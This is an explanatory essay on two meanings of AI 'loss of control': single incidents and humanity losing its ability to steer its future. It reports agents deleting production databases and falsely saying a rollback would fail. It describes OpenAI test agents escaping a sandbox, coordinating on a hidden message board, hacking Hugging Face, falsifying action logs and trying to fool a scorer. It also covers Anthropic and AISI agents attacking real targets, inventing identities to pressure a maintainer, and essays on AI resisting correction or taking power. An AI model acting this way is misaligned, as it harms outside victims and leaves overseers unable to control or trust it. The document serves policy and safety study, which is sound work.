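# AI "loss of control": the single incident and the loss of humanity's ability to steer its future

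## One phrase, two meanings

"Loss of control" is a category of risk in AI policy, and writers use the phrase for two things of very different scale. One is an incident in which an AI system does something that the people running it did not want, and the harm stays local. The other is humanity losing the ability to decide its own future, perhaps for good. The phrase now appears in laws, government reports and company safety policies, often with no sign of which meaning the writer intends. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control events from public sources, an AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date".

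An example of the smaller kind occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding tool from the company Replit. The project was under a freeze, a protective setting that should have stopped all changes to the live system. The tool deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of the development database from the one customers depend on.

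The larger kind is so far hypothetical. In one version, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over decisions and work, without any one system breaking loose. For example, firms might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, and governments might follow. After some decades, people could find that they can no longer command resources or change outcomes, even where most of them want to. Some writers imagine a faster version, in which a powerful system escapes from its developer's laboratory and nobody can stop it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found both versions under the same heading, next to worries about systems in use today.

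Official texts disagree on where "loss of control" begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, considered a coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. In their reading, the incident counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not under the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that some thirty countries commissioned.

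### Terms

Two longer terms distinguish the meanings. *Incident-scale loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside what its operator or developer intended or allowed, in a bounded episode with local effects. *Civilizational-scale loss of control* means that humanity loses the ability to steer its future, permanently or with no clear way to regain it. "Loss of control" alone is best kept for quotations and for discussing writers who don't specify which meaning they intend.

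An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. The developer builds the underlying model, and the operator runs it on a given task. One organisation can do both, but the two are often separate. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, describes a case where they were separate. Anthropic developed the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS, a rental management platform, ran the agent through a coding tool called Cursor. The deletion put PocketOS out of action for 30 hours.

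Misalignment means a system pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. A system that does so covertly is scheming. An incident can happen without either, as when the PocketOS agent, according to the OECD, misread a routine task. A test environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off set of computers where a developer tries out a model, with barriers that should keep its actions away from real systems. Several of the best-known recent incidents began when an agent got past those barriers.

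### Four questions

The two meanings give different answers to four questions.

| Question | Incident scale | Civilizational scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | An operator or developer | Humanity as a whole |
| Over what? | The behaviour of an AI system on a task | The direction of society |
| How much harm follows? | Local harm, sometimes none | Harm to everyone, up to extinction |
| Can anyone regain control? | Yes, usually at modest cost | No, or by no clear route |

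*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is relative both to the person or group who holds it and to the level at which they hold it. One party can lose control in a situation where another keeps it. Lemkin could not make the agent respect the freeze, but Replit could still change the product around the agent, and did. Readers can't judge how worried to be about a "loss of control" unless the text says who lost it.

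Most definitions of loss of control are about control over the machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the phrase for the situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, AI could take that ability away by disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. They also observe that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, although it is not always clear how. People could also lose influence without losing control of any AI system. In a gradual disempowerment, every agent might do exactly as its operator asks, and a count of disobedient agents would stay at zero throughout. *The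 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, accordingly includes cases in which people cede control passively.

Barrett and colleagues report that one strand of the literature treats losing control of an AI as a harm in itself, whatever follows, while the more common view treats it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The common view fits single incidents well, since an agent can exceed its permissions without doing any damage, but it fits the civilizational scale badly, because people who can never again choose their own future have already lost a great deal, even if AI systems look after them. Many writers therefore count such an outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

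The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency plan on this distinction. If regaining control is impossible, only work done beforehand to limit what an AI system can attack will help. If it is extremely costly, responders can still try to contain and neutralise the system. Gruetzemacher uses "incident" in the title for events far more serious than a deleted database, so readers cannot tell from that word alone which meaning of "loss of control" is intended.

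A single case can combine answers from both columns of the table. For example, an AI agent at an electricity company might black out half a country for a week. One operator would have lost control of one system, as at Replit, but the harm would not be local, and humanity could still steer its future. Neither definition fits such a case, and much of what worries governments falls between the two.

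### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose two measures for classifying such cases. Severity is how many people an event harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which includes both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting any process it has already started. They compare it to a row of falling dominoes, where persistence depends on whether someone can stop the row partway, not on whether the fallen pieces can be stood up again.

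The Replit deletion is low in both severity and persistence. It harmed one user's project, and once the data was deleted there was nothing left to stop. If Lemkin had never recovered his data, the incident would have been more severe but no more persistent. An agent that copied itself across thousands of rented computers and did little with them would cause little harm but be very hard to stop. Civilizational-scale loss of control ranks highest on both measures.

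Persistence is closely related to whether anyone can regain control, but it concerns the harm as well as the system. An operator might shut down an agent within a minute and then spend months fighting a computer worm the agent had released.

When researchers have described "loss of control" in detail, they have had large-scale harm in mind. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the other eight included engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The lowest damage estimate was about $30 billion. None of the 12 resembles the wiping of a company database, the sort of event that now fills lists of "loss of control" incidents.

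### How the phrase entered government

The worry is much older than its place in policy. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK Parliament's upper chamber, traces it to the early days of computer science and cites an essay by Alan Turing. Later writing on AI safety concentrated on superintelligent machines, hypothetical systems that outdo people at every cognitive task. *Signals in the Noise* uses Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* as its example of that literature's outlook, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not, which results in an existential risk. Writers with this outlook had little need for a word for small cases. The phrase "loss of control" was not yet standard either. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never use it, and the researchers suspect that it is a fairly new label.

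Governments took up the subject in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The countries present signed a declaration warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) at the same summit. The first International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. It distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight.

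During 2025 the phrase "loss of control" entered law and emergency planning. The EU's code of practice listed it as a systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 included it among the critical safety incidents that large developers must report, and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. The UK government commissioned a study of emergency response from the research organisation RAND, which was delivered in July. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) made a clear, shared definition, agreed by governments and developers, one of its main recommendations. In October the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said publicly that his organisation was thinking about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, but that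 he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

This move probably led people to use the phrase for smaller events. A regulator can use a report that a model ignored a command to shut down, but not one that humanity has lost its future. Engineers had also long used the phrase for small events. Stix and colleagues note that in car safety "loss of control" can mean a vehicle leaving its driver's intended path, and in aviation an aircraft leaving its planned flight path. Barrett and colleagues work from a broader tradition in safety engineering, which holds that whenever a system with controls leaves its safe limits, someone or something has lost control of it. A reader with that background would see the Replit case as a clear example.

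The disagreement began to look like more than a quarrel about wording in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported further unauthorised actions by agents against real targets. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, placed these cases at Level 2 on a "loss of control" scale from 0 to 5. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

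People disagreed at once about what had happened. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the first real instance of a "loss-of-control scenario", though the immediate consequences were limited. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word "rogue" and said the agent had a task and cheated. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent that cheats its way past a barrier has acted outside what its operator allowed, even if it has not rebelled.

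The House of Lords Library wrote, for a debate in January 2026, that experts agreed AI systems were "currently not capable of undermining human control". By August, the same events had made this wrong as a claim about operators' control of their agents, though it was still tenable as a claim about humanity's control of its future.

The double meaning affects how people estimate risk and how they report and count incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that expert opinion on the likelihood of "loss of control" varies greatly, and some of that variation could come from experts answering different questions. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, and the total includes systems that lied or ignored instructions. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had warned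 of "crying wolf" over events that fall short of actual loss of control.

The remaining one is arguing from the small scale to the large. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune (2026) that the breach did not prove AI had become an independent intelligence. An argument from a breached test environment to a claim about humanity's future needs several more premises, which are easy to miss when "loss of control" describes both the breach and that future.

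## The incident-scale meaning

An event counts as an incident-scale loss of control if it meets three conditions:

1. An AI system departs from what its operator or developer intended or allowed.
2. The departure is the system's own action, and no person brought it about by misusing the system.
3. Somebody who was supposed to be in charge could not prevent the departure, or could not stop it in time.

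Many failures of AI systems meet only one or two of these conditions. A chatbot that invents a court case has done something its developer didn't intend, but a careful lawyer can look the case up and discard the answer. When a thief uses an agent to break into a bank, the agent is doing what its operator, the thief, wants.

### Applying the conditions

Intent is hard to pin down, because nobody writes out everything an agent may do. According to an explanation reported by PBS, agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their original instructions. This test is far too broad, because people use agents so that they don't have to outline every action. An agent told to book a train, for example, has to open a timetable that nobody mentioned. A better test is whether the operator would have refused if the agent had asked first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their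 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes roughly this distinction: OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to "leave the building".

The same question helps separate a loss of control from a vague instruction. If an operator writes "tidy up the database" and the agent deletes some old records, the operator may well have meant that, and the fault is mostly in the wording. But no sensible reading of the instruction covers emailing the customers as well.

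The departure must be the system's own action, which excludes hijacking as well as misuse. When an outsider hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the operator has lost control to another person, which is a familiar security problem. The case is different when an agent follows commands from another agent, because there may be no person who wanted the result.

"Own action" describes where the behaviour came from. It does not settle who is to blame, though some critics fear that people will think it does. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to AI companies describing the July 2026 break-in as the work of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the design of the environment and the decisions of managers risk building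 the company's defence for it. They are right about blame, but the description can still be accurate, just as an owner may have to pay when a dog, acting on its own, bites a postman.

Like a loss-of-control incident, an ordinary software fault departs from what people intended and happens without misuse. A faulty program, however, does the same wrong thing whenever the same circumstances recur, and correcting the faulty line usually ends the problem. An AI agent chooses its steps to reach a goal, so if someone blocks one route, it may find another. The boundary between the two isn't sharp. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent misread a routine task, is close to an ordinary bug.

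The sensible deadline for stopping a departure "in time" is the moment it begins to affect people or systems that the operator had not agreed to put at risk. An off switch is not enough to meet that deadline if nobody knows there is a reason to use it.

A security breach usually has a person behind it, but the victim may be unable to tell whether one does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system drove from start to finish, and the company published it before it knew whose agents they were. The incident was a security breach for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI, which was running the agents.

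### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full ability. It meant each agent to work alone and kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

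In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May, two months earlier, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to get around the block, failed, and happened to leave a file on the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access in late May, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the later emergency did not know about the message board or grasp its importance.

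On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and its message board. The on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. By late on 4 July, the agents had generated so much traffic that the service failed. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

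On 8 July agents rebuilt the message board by a different method and got back onto the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

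On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside its systems.

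The agents did all this to try to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and many tasks were impossible by the permitted route. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without solving anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they set about fooling it. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described the attack on Hugging Face as a hunt for test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR, which had many more transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the strings were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any score.

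The agents clearly departed from what OpenAI intended. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one target. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching the goal. Another held back for similar reasons until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began growing quickly, more than 90% soon joined.

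No person directed the attack either, although OpenAI had made it more likely. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had then given it impossible tasks. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found that wherever they explained this in their reasoning, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. That makes the case a weaker example of scheming than this might suggest.

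#### Who stopped it

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a concerned customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a monitoring alert finally triggered a full investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies shared what they knew. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported. OpenAI ended the test runs, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down every job using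 that family of research models. On 29 July it found one more version running.

OpenAI lost control, regained part of it on 5 July, lost it again on 8 July, and recovered it over several days from 19 July. The alert of 27 June is harder to classify. OpenAI could have ended the run that day, but its staff looked at the evidence and let it continue, which is different from being unable to stop it. However, they could only have made a real choice if they had understood what the agents were doing, and by OpenAI's account the people in charge of the response still did not understand it a week later.

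Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that OpenAI had proper control in the first place. She told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading packages. Khlaaf has audited systems of the kind used inside nuclear plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. OpenAI never established control by that standard. Ordinary software companies use a looser standard, under which OpenAI had control until the agents found a hole in its barrier that it didn't know about. The looser standard fits the usual sense of "lose" better, though it is generous to OpenAI.

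#### The harm

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

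#### The limits of the outside review

Much of what is public about the agents' reasoning comes from the METR and Redwood review, which had a narrow scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended and how well the company responded. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although METR says it noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

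The evidence was also hard to work with. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could not question the main model. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents made errors that took the researchers some time to catch, and METR cannot rule out that the agents were deceptive. At least 96 transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

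The review is still strong evidence that the agents departed from their task without human direction, because the messages and transcripts show it repeatedly. It provides almost no evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop them, so readers have to rely on the company for that. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

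#### What people called it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" the same day. Soon afterwards, according to Forkast, Altman described it on a podcast as "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident". In its August account, OpenAI went further, writing of a "warning shot" and "dangerous actions that no human directed". Altman remained wary of reading too much into the event. He told Axios that he would not treat Hugging Face as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto", and based his case for caution on the speed of progress instead.

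Others used different terms. Calvin spoke of "loss-of-control incidents". *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed the event to a malfunction and "a failure in control and containment".

These names put the event in different categories. "Security incident" is accurate for Hugging Face, but it leaves out that the intruder belonged to the company making the statement. "Malfunction" suggests an ordinary fault, but an ordinary fault would not have come back by another route two days after the repair. OpenAI comes closest to describing a loss of control when it refers to actions that no human directed.

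### Harder cases

In the Hugging Face case there was a barrier, and agents got past it. Other incidents lack one or the other.

Jason Lemkin never had control over the live database, although he believed that the freeze on his Replit project gave it to him. Replit established that control only afterwards, with its new safeguards.

A smaller case from February 2025 involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval before placing an order, but this time it didn't. Fowler lost control for that one step and regained it immediately, though the money was already spent. The event meets all three conditions, so even a minor incident can count as a loss of control in this sense.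 Anyone who finds that absurd is probably thinking of the civilizational meaning, or wants a minimum level of harm as a fourth condition.

#### Claude and the open internet

Anthropic's cases are harder because no barrier kept the models off the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet open.

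Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

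Anthropic never established control over where these agents could go, so it had no such control to lose. For months, it did not know that no barrier was in place. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. A later search found a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its view on whether the models had also departed from what it intended. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this judgment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it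 clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified a bias towards evidence that justified continuing and a reckless persistence with the task.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its case is closer to one of vague instructions, since the prompt set no limits on where to look and the real company had the right name. The Mythos 5 case, which came from the same misconfiguration, looks more like a genuine departure.

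Anthropic had not regained control when the research model stopped itself, because nobody there had intervened or even knew that the run had gone wrong. When the researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it kept attacking on most attempts, so its stopping, though welcome, may have been luck.

The same distinction applies to a case in which an agent filed practice visa forms on a live government website. If the agent had a practice site and moved to the live one by itself, the operator lost control. If the operator had connected the agent to the live site by mistake, control was never established, as with Anthropic, even though the forms would look the same to the official who received them.

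#### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left its agents' internet access open during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

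A loss of control does not require an escape. AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox or tried to. The agents used access that AISI had left open for downloading tools to do things AISI would not have allowed.

The vague-instruction defence is partly right here. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models that had been through alignment training. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and instructions that don't mention fake identities are hard to read as permission to invent them.

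AISI lost control of the agents' conduct on 25 July, when the behaviour began, and regained it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was faster than OpenAI's response, but for the previous three days nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

### Harm and control

The harm in these cases is a poor guide to how much control anyone had lost. AISI's agents spent days trying to deceive real people, but its investigators found no resulting harm. The case was a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI says that in several instances human vigilance narrowly prevented harm. Opus 4.7 was less devious but did more damage. It used basic techniques to get into a real company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted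 records. A proper check of the network settings would have prevented the incident.

How much harm an incident causes depends heavily on the victim. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that defends itself with AI, and that similar intrusions elsewhere could easily have done more damage. Anthropic's cases support this. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything wrong. If OpenAI's agents had picked a less watchful company, OpenAI would have had just as little control over them, but the harm might have been far greater. California officials, who judge incidents largely by harm, decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below their reporting threshold.

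The degree of control lost depends on factors such as how far the system went beyond its limits, how long it took anyone to notice, and what the operator could still do. Even the Hugging Face breach was only a partial loss by the last measure. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

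## The civilizational-scale meaning

If a model were at large and nobody could find it or shut it off, people could still hold elections, sign treaties and change their minds about AI. Civilizational-scale loss of control begins only when people can no longer do such things effectively and have no clear way to regain that ability. The behaviour of any particular AI system is at most a cause of this loss.

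### Three outcomes

Writers often treat three different outcomes as one. Humanity could die out. It could survive but be powerless, at the mercy of AI systems that have no use for it. Or people could live well, perhaps better than now, under arrangements they can never change.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the possibilities differently, into extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and permanent disempowerment. In their account, disempowerment may come with survival and material prosperity, so the category covers both a miserable captivity and a comfortable one.

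Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to establish, because people live in many places under different conditions and some could adapt even after a global disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could bring down a power grid or start a war doesn't explain that. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster, but anyone who predicts it has to show why people could not take back the control they had handed over.

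*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes absolute disempowerment from relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs even in a rich economy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. In the relative form, people may stay wealthy while AI systems make more and more economic decisions, until almost all activity serves purposes unrelated to human needs.

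The idea that people could lose control of their future and still live comfortably is older than AI. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political writer, described a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" and kept people in perpetual childhood. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies his description to an AI system that really does serve human welfare. People's power to overrule such a system can interfere with its plans, even plans to make them happy. If the system's only goal is welfare, it loses little by removing that power, because people stay well off. A single well-meaning system could therefore rationally end human control, without any pressure from competitors. To rule this out, a designer would have to treat people's say in decisions as valuable in itself.

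Not everyone would call the comfortable outcome a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative economic disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. But they concede that a culture in which human art flourished while its influence shrank is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Someone who cares mainly about living standards might well prefer the comfortable outcome to the present.

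In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason for treating the outcomes together. He thinks about how much of humanity's potential is lost, and draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. By that measure, a future in which alignment fails completely is almost as bad as a barren Earth. This suits someone weighing the very long run, but it is little help to an official writing an emergency plan, who needs to know whether people will be alive. Disempowerment could also end in extinction, which Kulveit and colleagues consider plausible because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources.

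### Why irreversibility matters most

If people in the comfortable outcome could vote the arrangement out next year, they would have very capable administrators, and nobody would say that humanity had lost control of its future. An AI-driven war that killed a billion people would be one of the worst events in history, but if the survivors rebuilt and governed themselves, humanity could still choose what to do next. Sienicki and Sienicki would not class such a war as existential, and they add that recovery need not bring back today's institutions.

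Severity is therefore a poor test for this kind of loss. Gruetzemacher notes that cases where regaining control is impossible will vary in severity and won't always end in catastrophe, though all will be locked in indefinitely. The comfortable outcome is extremely persistent, but it is highly severe only if losing one's say counts as a serious harm.

Loss of control in this sense requires humanity to permanently lose its ability to choose. Other irreversible changes aren't enough, since people make them all the time and can still make decisions afterward, as they did after hunting the dodo to extinction.

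Christiano gave Filan several reasons why people might be unable to reverse a handover to AI. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who dislike the results have nobody else to give the work to, and agreeing to do without AI would be a hard coordination problem. The AI systems might also be able to stop people from taking back control. Christiano imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. By the time people realised things were going badly, the systems might have taken over the machinery people would have used to replace them.

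He also worried that people might stop wanting to go back. A society's values can change, and people at the end of a bad path may be content with where they are, with no outsider to suggest trying again. This case is the hardest to judge, because values have always changed and nobody calls the abolition of slavery a loss of control. A change in values would count as a loss of control if something other than people's own reflection had caused it, but those people might have no way to tell.

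People living through such a loss could see that every route back was closed at the time, but they could not know that it would stay closed. Many governments have looked unshakeable a few years before they fell. Most definitions allow for this uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues write of an "effectively irreversible" loss, and the first International AI Safety Report required only that there be no clear path to regaining control. By the report's weaker standard, humanity could lose control and regain it a decade later.

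### The active route

In the active route, AI systems resist correction and take power. Its best-known theorists are Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith. According to Chin and colleagues, Russell's *Human Compatible* treats control as the problem of getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions.

Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve over a long period, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference, including from people who might correct it. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to prevent correction, and to behave well until it can do so. It needn't be conscious or hate anyone to have this reason. Carlsmith's 2022 analysis concerns systems of this kind, which are highly capable, can plan and act, and have objectives that could conflict with human interests. Sienicki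 and Sienicki, discussing Carlsmith's work, point out that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. Whether one does depends on the system and the constraints around it.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that whoever holds it can override everyone else. In the classic story, one system gains this advantage suddenly and surprises its makers.

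Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) calls that story improbable and, in its second half, offers another that involves many systems instead of one. Developers train a model by keeping whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system will score well because good scores earn it influence. Testing may not weed out such a system, since it has every reason to look good in tests, and if AI systems do the testing, they may also seek influence. For years these systems make themselves useful. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. By then they are too sophisticated for people to get rid of. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order one day and it isn't carried out.

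The argument depends on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano wrote that he did not know the answer. It could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and few goals match what developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

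An active takeover is clearly connected to the incident-scale meaning because it also involves a system defying its operator. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face, although they were only trying to pass a test. A takeover would be defiance of the same general kind on a much larger scale, and nobody would be able to end it.

### The passive route

In the passive route, people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. The first half of Christiano's essay traces this to the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and an investor can increase wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Machine learning is good at hitting measured targets, so progress on the easy goals could outpace progress on the hard ones. The police might reduce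 reports by suppressing complaints, and advisers might mislead investors into thinking their money is changing the world. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job also becomes too complicated, and they automate it.

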